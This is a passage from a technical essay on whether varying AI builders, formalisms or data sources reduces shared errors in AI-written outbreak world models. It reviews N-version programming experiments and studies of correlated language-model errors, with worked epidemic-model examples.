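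Different programming languages didn't prevent the mistake. Of the 761 pairs of programs in different languages, 146 had a value for φ because both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases. These 81 pairs aren't independent evidence, though. The counts imply that 80 of them come from the same 16 programs (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust).

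Changing the agent helped a little at most. Among pairs of programs where φ was defined, 34 of 52 (65%) from the same agent failed identically, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) from different agents. OpenAI's Codex stood out because none of its programs failed. Each combination was tried only once, so the experiment cannot show how much of this was luck.

The ratio of 429 to 115 also makes most of the programs look more independent than they were. One program failed on 10,469 cases, nearly always alone, and that many failures raises the number of coincident failures expected by chance. Without that program, only about 31 coincident failures would be expected if the programs were independent, while the observed number would hardly change. The observed number would then be about fourteen times the expected number, instead of less than four times.

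### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence for N-version programming. Most of the fall came from outvoting the one very bad program. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Source of failures | Average per single program | Average per group of three |
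|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared cases | 157 | 131 |
| Other failures of the worst program | 209 | about 0 |
| Everything else | 21 | about 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program, but only a sixth of the failures from the shared mistake. Likewise, it reduced the 95th percentile only from 429 failures to 419, but the maximum from 10,469 to 419.

The reason is that a group of three still fails if two of its members have the mistake. If a share q of a large pool of programs has it, the probability that a random group fails is

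3q² − 2q³

Here q is 18/48, or 0.375, so 32 per cent of the groups would be wrong, which is only slightly better than a single program. Voting makes no difference at q = 0.5 and increases the error above that. If 60 per cent of builders made the mistake, 65 per cent of the groups would be wrong.

A joint-acceptance rule, under which the system acts only when all three programs agree, reduces this kind of error. All three have the circle mistake in only 816 of the 17,296 groups, so the system would give a wrong answer on about 20 cases in a million on average, instead of 131. However, it would stop whenever the programs disagreed.

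### Which differences between builders matter

Nogueira and colleagues' study is much larger and varies the builders more systematically. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompts. One prompt simply asked for a solution, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional approach. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, so the results describe problems of medium difficulty. They also discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

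On average, reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting delivered less than half of what independence would have allowed. Effectiveness depended mainly on whether the programs came from different language models:

| What the programs in a group share or mix | Three programs: shared | Three programs: mixed | Five programs: shared | Five programs: mixed |
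|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The mixed figures are the same in every row because a random group usually varies in every factor. Each row therefore shows how much effectiveness a group loses when one factor is held constant. Most groups from a single language model still contained several programming languages and prompting styles, but their effectiveness was only 0.27. Asking one language model for versions in different programming languages is therefore a weak substitute for using different language models.

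Asking for an unconventional approach made little difference even to how the code looked. But no prompt told a builder to use a particular algorithm or question a particular assumption, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of more specific instructions.

Nogueira and colleagues measured how correlated failures were between pairs of programs that each failed at least one test. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is FᵢFⱼ/T. The correlation score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual number exceeds the expected number. The score averaged 2.04, and about 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. Pairs from the same language model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models, while sharing a prompting style made a difference of only 0.03.

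On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average score rose to 3.39. Some of this rise is an artefact of the number of tests. The score equals φ√(T − 1), so the same correlation produces a higher score when there are more tests, and a typical problem had 10 ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases. The two average scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so programs did share more failures on edge cases, but the increase was proportionally smaller than the rise in score. The increase still matters for safety, because a staffing plan is most likely to fail in an unusual outbreak.

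### Why groups from one language model looked more reliable

Groups of programs from a single language model were slightly more reliable than mixed groups, which seems to contradict the other results. Reliability was 0.92 against 0.90 for groups of three, and 0.94 against 0.91 for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to the entry test, because more programs from strong language models pass it.

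Suppose a strong language model and a weak one each write 75 programs for a problem, and 60 of the strong model's programs pass the entry test but only 20 of the weak model's do. The strong model's programs can form 34,220 groups of three and the weak model's only 1,140, so nearly 97 per cent of the single-model groups come from the strong model. It supplies only about 59 per cent of the programs in the mixed groups. The single-model groups are more reliable because they contain better programs, even though voting improves their reliability less.

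A user who knows which language model is best may not need a group. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. The pairing with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five, so some combinations are much better than average. Voting among five programs from two weak language models was less reliable than using the programs individually.

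The comparison with the best single model applies to majority voting, where two weak programs can overrule a strong one. Under a joint-acceptance rule, a weak extra model can add false alarms but not missed hazards.

### Same fault, different failures

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs written for fifteen problems. In one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but these programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. In another problem, 254 programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four language models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models avoided the fault.

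Two outbreak models that both omit waning immunity could likewise differ on many staffing plans because one assumes longer hospital stays. This difference would protect the city on some plans, but it wouldn't show that the builders had thought of different risks.

### Shared errors when language models answer questions

Studies outside programming cover many more language models. Gorbett and colleagues come closest to a joint-acceptance rule, because they count how often two models both accept a false claim, which corresponds to both passing an unsafe plan. They tested 15 openly available language models on five sets of true and false claims. They trained a simple classifier to read each verdict from the language model's internal activity.

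Pairing language models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim hardly changed, going from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with the first type and from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with the second. This is partly because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the rate with the second type was 8.4 per cent for both same-family and cross-family pairs.

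Individual error rates accounted for about half of the joint errors under their formula, so a moderate drop in correlation affects only the other half. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. Measuring particular pairs would therefore help far more than choosing builders by family.

It is less clear whether better language models share more errors or fewer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was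 also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes. Among 130 models, they compared those of similar ability from different developers, using a score that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

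Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where strong language models had less in common with the others. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Kim's and Goel's groups checked whether two models give the same wrong answer, whereas Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs fail the same test, even with different outputs. Strong models in the programming study also avoided simple faults that the weak ones shared. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can be wrong in only one way, so two models can miss the same hazard for unrelated reasons.

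### Adding more builders

A city that can afford hundreds of outbreak models might hope that numbers will make up for correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

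where φ̄ is the average pairwise correlation. Kohli measured φ̄ at 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much human annotators disagreed, but this estimate explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall, or 14 per cent with a finer scale. The result is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, whose difficulty function depends on who is building. It suggests that language models and people often find different cases hard, so a human expert may be poor at predicting where AI builders will fail together.

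Average pairwise correlation also says surprisingly little about how often every builder is wrong, which is what matters under a joint-acceptance rule. Suppose four unsafe plans are equally likely, and each of three models misses two of them:

| | Model A misses | Model B misses | Model C misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | plans 1 and 2 | plans 1 and 3 | plans 1 and 4 | plan 1 |
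| Second set | plans 1 and 2 | plans 1 and 3 | plans 2 and 3 | none |

In both sets, every model is wrong half the time and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the first set misses a quarter of the hazards and the second misses none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the gap for 67 language models, including some of the strongest of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent. The predicted and observed rates agreed for pairs but diverged as Chen added models. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems. These counts are small, but they suggest that there are some problems on which every available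 builder fails.

Chen also found that the format of a question affects how often every model gets it wrong. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always had the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options and asked 79 of the questions again, every model was wrong on 10 of them. With 50 models and four options, at least one model will usually guess correctly. A builder of a world model has no list of options to guess from, so multiple-choice results probably underestimate how often all the builders would fail together.

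A group of different language models is still more accurate than repeated attempts by one, provided the models are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best model with three answers from different models of similar accuracy. The errors had a correlation of 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the different models, and the mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average.

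### Where the shared errors come from

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for shared errors. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they probably pick up the same textbook habits and popular mistakes. For instance, a language model that has seen the standard formula for a circumcircle many times may use it too readily. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, which would require training comparable language models on separate data. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorised solutions explain their results, because the strongest models should then have had the most correlated failures, but they didn't. However, two language models can learn the same bad shortcut without having memorised the same answer.

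The evidence is better that models with a common origin share errors. On the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. But company names don't always show which models will make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A city that hires two AI builders may not be able to find out whether their models are related.

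A shared component can hide an error completely. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three neural networks to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. All three used the same fixed vision network and differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement between the three predictions fell by about a quarter. The predictions relied on the pusher's speed and not on how the block had responded. These were learned world models, but models written as programs could have the same problem if they all relied on one faulty software library.

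Builders can also share errors because the specification they work from is ambiguous or incomplete, like the shared diagram of health states that leaves out waning immunity. The right remedy is a better specification, which would help every builder at once, rather than a change of builders.

### From programs to AI-written world models

The findings about programs apply most directly to faults in code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes how language models now write world models ranging from simple state machines to complete simulators, all of which are programs. An AI builder that confuses two circles in a radar program could make the same mistake in a simulator. But the builder of a world model must also decide what to include in it, which the contest problems already specified.

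*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. The researchers asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal world models with several players, chance events and hidden information. The language models produced 135 world models of nine simple games for which the researchers had written reference models. Of these, 134 passed strict checks for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the reference. Claude Opus 5's world model of one bidding game included bids that the description ruled out, and grew to 101 states.

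How closely a model matched its reference depended more on the game than on the language model that built it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across games and from 0.17 to 0.50 across language models. This resembles the uneven difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but it doesn't prove that the builders share errors. Djaffal and colleagues point out that some games probably allow several reasonable models, and two builders can depart from the reference in different directions.

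In open-ended situations, the usual error changed from adding elements to omitting them. Four of the five language models included, on average, only 21 to 38 per cent of the elements the researchers expected. Such omissions are the main worry for an outbreak model. The builders also made different basic choices. Chance events appeared in 10 of 11 valid models from Claude Opus 5 but in only 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A model without chance events cannot calculate a 1 per cent risk that the hospital will run out of beds. Djaffal and colleagues didn't count how often the builders omitted the same element or run a planner on the models, so the overlap in missed hazards remains unknown.

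*VisualPatchWorld* gives a smaller example of how a second language model can help. Its method asks a language model for several candidate programs and keeps the one that best predicts the data. For the two-jointed robot arm, the improvement came from candidates that calculated the fingertip's position from the joint angles. Qwen3-Coder never generated such a candidate, so choosing among its programs couldn't help. With the other two language models, the method did better than its rivals. More attempts by one builder don't help if it never produces the right mechanism, which a different builder may produce right away.

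It seems reasonable to expect that AI-written world models will also have correlated errors, and that changing the language model will help more than rewording a general prompt. The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. The effectiveness of 0.44 was for majority voting on contest problems that came with tests, after the worst programs had been removed. A city would instead use a joint-acceptance rule on models it can test only against a few past outbreaks, and it could not easily tell which builder was the equivalent of GPT-OSS for epidemiology.

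## Assigning different formalisms

Having AI programmers use different programming languages did little to make their errors differ. Modelling formalisms vary more deeply, because each handles time, chance and simultaneous events in its own way. Differential equations describe an outbreak as flows between groups of people, while a discrete-event model can follow each patient through admission, treatment and discharge. Two builders using different formalisms might leave out different things, but they might also start from the same wrong number.

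### What a formalism fixes

The outbreak model so far consists of ordinary differential equations. The table compares them with four other formalisms that could describe the same city.

| Formalism | Time | Chance | Simultaneous events | Awkward to express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Continuous | None, unless the builder adds random terms | All flows run at once | Individual people, queues |
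| Markov chain | Continuous or in steps | Every move has a probability or rate that depends only on the present state | One at a time, if time is continuous | Anything that depends on how long a state has lasted |
| Discrete-event model | A clock jumps from one event to the next | Durations can follow any distribution | A rule decides which goes first | Quantities that change smoothly |
| Petri net | None in the basic form | None in the basic form | Events can occur independently or compete for a resource | In the basic form, a rule that applies only when something has run out |
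| Probabilistic program | Whatever the builder programs | Random choices, including unknown parameters | Whatever the builder programs | Very little, but exact checking may be impossible |

A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. In a hospital, the transition "admit a patient" might take one token each from "waiting", "free beds" and "free nurses" and put one in "occupied beds". Admission can happen only if all three tokens are there, so a shortage of nurses blocks it without any extra rule. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that makes random choices and can use observations. It might draw R0 from between 1.5 and 3, simulate the outbreak, and give more weight to the runs that match the hospital's admissions so far.

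Many entries in the table are defaults that a determined builder can get around. For example, splitting the infectious compartment of a Markov chain into several consecutive stages makes infectious periods less variable. Some formalisms also overlap. A Petri net whose transitions have exponentially distributed delays describes a continuous-time Markov chain, and software can translate one into the other. A city that assigned these two formalisms to different builders would get the same mathematics in different notation.

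Engineers have forced differences of this superficial kind in real systems. *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology* (Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues, 1984) describes two control systems for the Boeing 757 and 767, each with two separately developed programs. To make the programs more distinct, the engineers had one look up values in a table and the other calculate them with polynomials. They also rewrote logical expressions with De Morgan's theorem, which turns "not (A and B)" into the equivalent "not A, or not B". This rewriting might expose a typing error or a faulty compiler, but it doesn't help if A is the wrong condition.

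### One imported case, two predictions

The differential equations and the Markov chain can have the same four compartments and rates and still produce very different results. Suppose one infected traveller arrives in a city of 100,000 people where nobody is immune, R0 is 2 and people stay infectious for five days on average.

In the differential equations, an outbreak with R0 above 1 always grows. To find its final size, divide the equation for S by the equation for R, which gives dS/dR = −R0 × S/N. If z is the share of the city that eventually catches the disease, the share that escapes is therefore

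1 − z = e^(−R0 z)

When R0 is 2, the solution is z ≈ 0.80, so the equations always predict that about 80 per cent of the city will be infected.

The Markov chain counts whole people. An infectious person infects others at rate β = 0.4 per day and recovers at rate γ = 0.2 per day, so the infectious period has an exponential distribution. The next thing to happen is an infection with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3 and a recovery with probability 1/3. Let q be the probability that the outbreak started by one person dies out early, while nearly everyone is still susceptible. If the person recovers first, it has died out. If they infect someone first, there are two people whose chains of infection must both die out, which has probability q². Hence

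q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is the probability that the outbreak dies out. The delay before an infected person becomes infectious doesn't affect this probability, since everyone who is infected becomes infectious eventually. So half the simulated outbreaks die out after a few cases, and the other half infect about 80 per cent of the city. The average is therefore about 40 per cent, though hardly any run is close to that.

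A discrete-event model could give a third answer. If everyone is infectious for exactly five days, the number of people an early case infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The probability q that the outbreak dies out then satisfies q = e^(−2(1 − q)), which gives 20 per cent. The Markov chain has the same mean infectious period and R0 but gives 50 per cent, because under its exponential distribution many people recover within a day or two and infect nobody.

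The disagreement shrinks quickly as cases accumulate. With ten imported cases instead of one, the outbreak dies out only if all ten chains of transmission do, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 in the Markov chain. In a large city with many cases, the proportions in the Markov chain follow the differential equations closely. A health department that starts modelling once it has a few dozen patients would therefore learn little from running both models about whether the outbreak will take off.

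### When the verdicts differ

A difference in predictions also matters only if it changes whether a plan is accepted. The example specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance that patients will outnumber staffed beds. If a plan provides 100 beds and a full outbreak needs 150, the differential equations predict a certain shortage and the Markov chain gives a shortage a probability of about one half, so the plan fails the specification under both models.

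The differential equations and the Markov chain can give different results for a plan that provides barely enough beds. At the peak, about 15 per cent of the city is infected at once. If 1 in 100 of those people needs a bed, the differential equations predict a demand of 153 beds, so a plan with 160 beds passes. The Markov chain uses whole people and random admissions. In an outbreak that takes off, its demand on the peak day varies around 153 beds with a standard deviation of about 12, and exceeds 160 about 28 per cent of the time. Since half the outbreaks take off, the overall risk of a shortage is about 14 per cent on that day alone, so the plan fails. The second formalism reveals a risk that the differential equations don't show, although a careful user of differential equations would have added a safety margin anyway.

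Suppose R0 is really 3, but both builders took the value 2 from the same handbook. A plan with 200 beds passes both models comfortably. In reality, about 30 per cent of the city is infected at the peak, so about 300 patients need a bed, and the outbreak takes off two thirds of the time. Both models give the same wrong verdict because they use the same wrong R0, despite their different formalisms.

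We can sort other errors the same way, by whether they come from the formalism or from what the builder put into it.

| Error in an outbreak model | Would a change of formalism help? |
|---|---|
| Bed demand has no random variation | Yes, if the second formalism includes chance |
| Infectious periods vary too much or too little | Yes, if the second builder has to choose a distribution and chooses a realistic one |
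| A second wave grows from a thousandth of an infected person | Yes, if the second model counts whole people |
| Patients wait for a nurse although the model gives them a bed at once | Probably, if the second formalism represents shared resources |
| R0 is wrong | No |
| Immunity never wanes | No, unless the new formalism leads the builder to reconsider what happens after recovery |
| The safety specification counts the wrong beds | No |

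Differential equations have the known weakness of allowing a fraction of a person to be infected. If immunity wanes slowly, the number of infected people can fall far below one between waves, and the equations will still produce a new wave from that fraction. In a Markov chain, the virus disappears when the number of infected people reaches zero. That may be more realistic, but the model can leave out the risk of another wave if its builder forgets that travellers will bring the virus back.

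The errors in the last three rows limit how much adding formalisms can help. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty common input makes every model miss 5 per cent of hazards, and that a weakness in each formalism makes it miss 5 per cent of the rest. Two models in the same formalism together miss 9.75 per cent of hazards if both always show its weakness. Two models in different formalisms with independent weaknesses together miss about 5.24 per cent, and a third formalism reduces this only to 5.01 per cent. After the second formalism, money is better spent on checking the inputs. Nobody has measured these two shares for actual world models.

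### Multi-paradigm modelling

Engineers already routinely combine formalisms, a practice called multi-paradigm modelling. *An introduction to multi-paradigm modelling and simulation* (Vangheluwe, de Lara and Mosterman, 2002) recommends modelling each part of a system in the formalism and at the level of detail that suit it best. It also maps the known translations between formalisms, so that a modeller can convert all the parts into one common formalism and simulate or analyse them together. Another option is co-simulation, in which each part keeps its own simulator and the simulators exchange values at agreed times. The Functional Mock-up Interface, a widely used standard, lets tools from different companies do this.

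For the staffing plan, a team might use differential equations for the spread of infection through the city, a discrete-event model for admissions and a Petri net for beds and nurses. This would probably be better than forcing everything into a single formalism, but it describes each part only once. If R0 is too low in the differential equations, the discrete-event model receives too few patients and the Petri net shows too many free beds, and the team has no second model of any part to check these results against.

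Errors in such a chain add up. If each of the three parts has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error, the combined model has a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one. With parallel models of the whole outbreak, a hazard would go undetected only if every model omitted it. The successes of multi-paradigm modelling are therefore no evidence that different formalisms reduce shared error. Translating a part produces a second model of it, which can reveal faults in the software tools but inherits the original's content, including its omissions.

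### Different algorithms and specification languages

The idea that different methods make a check stronger is older than electronic computers. Dionysius Lardner wrote in 1834 that having separate people repeat a calculation is a good check, and that the check is "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods" (quoted in Avizienis, 1990, in *Software Fault Tolerance*).

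An experiment at UCLA in 1977 tried this with a simple physical model. The program had to calculate how temperatures change at points in a flat region, and the researchers specified three algorithms and gave each team one of them. According to Slivinski and colleagues, they then selected seven programs, arranged them in 12 groups of three and ran each group on 32 test cases:

| Programs wrong in a group of three | Number of cases |
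|---|---|
| None | 290 |
| One | 71 |
| Two | 18 |
| Three | 5 |

These counts imply that a program was wrong about 10.6 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have been wrong in about 12 cases, but this happened in 23. The comparison is rough because the groups reused the same seven programs, some of which were probably worse than others. The experiment also had no control group in which all the teams used one algorithm, so it cannot show whether assigning three algorithms helped. Slivinski and colleagues conclude from the early UCLA experiments that N-version programming may not be effective if most defects are missing functions, and this lesson applies directly to outbreak models.

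John Kelly and Avizienis later varied the specification language. They specified an airport scheduler in English, in a semi-formal program design language called PDL, and in OBJ, a formal language that defines operations by the equations they must satisfy. Programmers wrote 18 versions, all in PL/I, and the researchers ran them on 100 test cases. The best version was right on 95 cases and the worst on 35.

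Accounts of the results differ widely. In Slivinski and colleagues' summary of all possible groups of three, two correct programs outvoted a wrong one 27.1 per cent of the time, two wrong programs outvoted a correct one 2.4 per cent of the time, and all three were wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a single program was wrong about 11 per cent of the time and a group of three 2.5 per cent. Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 27 per cent for single programs and 20 per cent for groups of three. The two sets of figures must measure different things, since voting looks much more useful in the first than in the second. Neither account compares groups that shared a specification language with groups that mixed them.

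The design has a more basic problem. In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson object that one person had written all three specifications, so their independence was "syntactic only". They also note that Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults. Avizienis himself writes that the three specifications "were derived together". If the person who wrote them had misunderstood how the airport worked, the programmers would have received the same misunderstanding whichever specification they used.

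In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992) examined nine versions of a communication protocol, based on specifications in three formal languages. They cite experimental evidence that a specification language's syntax and semantics can strongly affect the programs people write from it. Using different specification languages is therefore a plausible way to force diversity, but this evidence doesn't show that it reduces shared errors.

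Avizienis also suggested that separate authors write two specifications in different formal languages and test them against each other before anyone starts programming. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that used two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent. This approach helps by finding and repairing errors early, even if the finished programs fail on the same cases. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, found that relatively formal notations reduced faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous specifications, but he doubted the value of routinely using several, because they might not be equivalent. He thought that in practice developers would use a single good method unless someone could prove that the specifications matched.

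### The reactor programs

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) is the best documented of the experiments that used more than one specification. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) describes how teams in England, Norway and Finland imitated a normal industrial project to produce three programs that shut down a nuclear reactor when its power rises too high. The teams wanted to test diversity and a specification language called X-SPEX, and to compare high-level with low-level programming languages. They used two specifications and two programming languages between them.

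After each team had tested its own program, the researchers ran the three against each other. Bishop reports that all the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements, which every team had started from. Five of these faults still appeared in only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently, and two appeared in two programs. Interpreting the requirements separately gave some protection against their flaws. Three programs are too few to tell how much the two specifications contributed to this.

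A follow-up used early versions of the programs, in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults, they compared the observed rate of coincident failure with the rate expected if the faults were independent. The ratio of observed to expected ranged from far above 1 to far below it. Most of the highest ratios came from known problems in the requirements, but two other patterns are also relevant to models in different formalisms.

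Some pairs of faults never caused a coincident failure, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. The same could happen with world models if one formalism is so cautious that its only errors are false alarms, and another is so optimistic that its only errors are missed hazards. The two models would then never be wrong about the same plan. Despite this apparent diversity, the optimistic model would add nothing under a joint-acceptance rule, because any plan the cautious model accepts is safe, so the optimistic model would accept it too.

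Other faults failed together far more often than expected, although they had nothing in common. The cause was the way the programs combined several conditions into one output, which was 1 if any of the conditions was true. A mistake in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. The verdict on a staffing plan works similarly if the plan counts as unsafe whenever any ward runs out of beds. Suppose two models have independent errors about the children's ward, with probabilities a and b, and that no other ward runs out with probability P₀. The errors change the verdict only in that situation, so the models are visibly wrong with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, and both are wrong with probability abP₀. The ratio to independence is

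abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀

If another ward runs out in nine cases out of ten, the two models are wrong together ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Bishop calls this error masking and notes that the missile-interceptor problem has many such combinations, so that problem may be close to a worst case. Some of the correlation between a city's models therefore comes from the safety specification, and no choice of formalisms will remove it. This correlation is harmless in itself, because masking makes each model look better without making joint failures more frequent. But it can make two good formalisms look like a bad pair unless the city also compares their predictions for each ward.

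### Programming languages

Experiments with programming languages give more consistent results. At the Karlsruhe research centre in Germany, three teams wrote reactor shutdown programs in three languages from one specification. Bishop reports 104 faults, of which 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. In ten cases, two of the three programs had a fault in common. Using different languages did not correct omissions or ambiguities in the specification.

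In the UCLA experiment with six programming languages, only two of 93 faults were common faults that came from the specification. One resulted from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to act on a change. The detailed specification and the strict rules for handling questions may explain this low number better than the use of different languages. Across several experiments, Bishop found fewer faults in highly structured languages such as Ada and Modula-2 than in low-level assembly language. The choice of language had little connection with common faults, or with how well the programs performed after acceptance testing.

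All these experiments involved only a few programs. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) drew on more than 2.5 million, submitted by people around the world to an online programming competition run at the University of Valladolid. Van der Meulen ran programs for many of the problems on thousands of test cases each and calculated how often pairs would fail together. For reliable programs, a pair failed together on average about a hundred times less often than a single program failed. Mixing C, C++ and Pascal improved on this only slightly.

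He found that Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in loops that repeat a step for every number from m to n, while C and C++ programmers made many different ones. A Pascal programmer writes only the two limits of such a loop, whereas a C or C++ programmer writes the starting value, the stopping condition and the increase separately. A language can therefore nearly eliminate one type of mistake, so a C program and a Pascal program will rarely share it. For this type of mistake, though, writing both programs in Pascal would be safer still.

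*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, a later study from City University London, tested several of the wider range of differences that a manager could require, alone and in combination, on a large population of programs. Some combinations reduced the probability of failure much more than leaving diversity to chance. But the gains varied greatly with the differences required and the programming problem, and the study rejects simple rules such as "the more diversity the better". It provides stronger evidence than the small experiments did that forced diversity can work, but it also suggests that a combination's success on one problem is a poor guide to its success on the next.

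### From programming languages to modelling languages

None of these experiments compared the errors of world models written in different formalisms. The results for programming languages, like those for AI-written programs, probably apply to coding mistakes in world models but are much less informative about what a builder chooses to include. A programming language mainly affects how people write down a given task, while the choice between differential equations and a Markov chain can determine whether a model includes chance at all.

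Specification languages are a closer comparison, because a specification also describes what a system should do and can leave things out. But the experiments with them are small, and the airport specifications were not written independently. The evidence supports the claim that a more precise notation reduces ambiguity, but it doesn't show that people using different notations will overlook different things.

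Modelling formalisms could still plausibly add more diversity, because they require builders to decide different things. Someone who builds a discrete-event model of a hospital has to decide how long patients stay and what happens when a ward is full, while someone who writes four differential equations can finish without considering either. To get this benefit, a city would have to give its builders only the description of the outbreak, without a common diagram of health states, and let each builder choose the states, rates and sources.

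Assigning a formalism may also add less diversity when the builder is an AI than when it is a human. People who work with discrete-event models often trained in logistics or hospital operations, so a city that hires one also gets their knowledge of queues and staff shortages. A language model has the same training whether it is asked for a discrete-event model or for differential equations. The assignment could still correct a known tendency, such as leaving out randomness. In Djaffal and colleagues' experiment, one language model included chance events in only 1 of its 11 valid world models. Telling it to write a Markov chain would at least have required it to put probabilities on what happens next, although those probabilities could still have been wrong.

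## Assigning different data sources

Changing the formalism doesn't help if both builders take the same wrong R0 from the same handbook. Giving them different data might help, since most numbers in an outbreak model come from records. "Different data" can mean three practices. A manager can split one dataset and give each builder a part. A manager can also give each builder a different record of the same outbreak, such as test results for one and hospital admissions for the other. In the third practice, which takes only one builder, engineers run identical copies of one program on slightly altered inputs.

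### Splitting one dataset

Suppose a city has records of n past patients and wants to know how long people stay in hospital on average. Individual stays have variance σ², and the records are independent of each other. A builder who averages all n records gets an estimate with variance σ²/n. If two builders get half the records each, each estimate has variance 2σ²/n, and the average of the two has variance

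¼ (2σ²/n + 2σ²/n) = σ²/n

This is the same variance the single builder had. The average of the two half-sample means is the mean of the whole sample, so the city gets exactly the same number. With more complicated models the two results can differ, but splitting the records never adds information.

Requiring every model to accept a plan doesn't change this conclusion. Suppose a model built from all the records predicts bed demand with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 10 beds. It will pass a plan that is 10 beds short 16 per cent of the time. Two models, each built from a different half of the records, have standard errors of about 14 beds. Each passes the plan 24 per cent of the time, and both pass it only 6 per cent of the time. But requiring both to pass also rejects 42 per cent of plans with 10 beds to spare. The city could instead use the single model and require about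 6 spare beds. It would then pass equally few of the plans that are 10 beds short, and reject only 34 per cent of those with 10 to spare.

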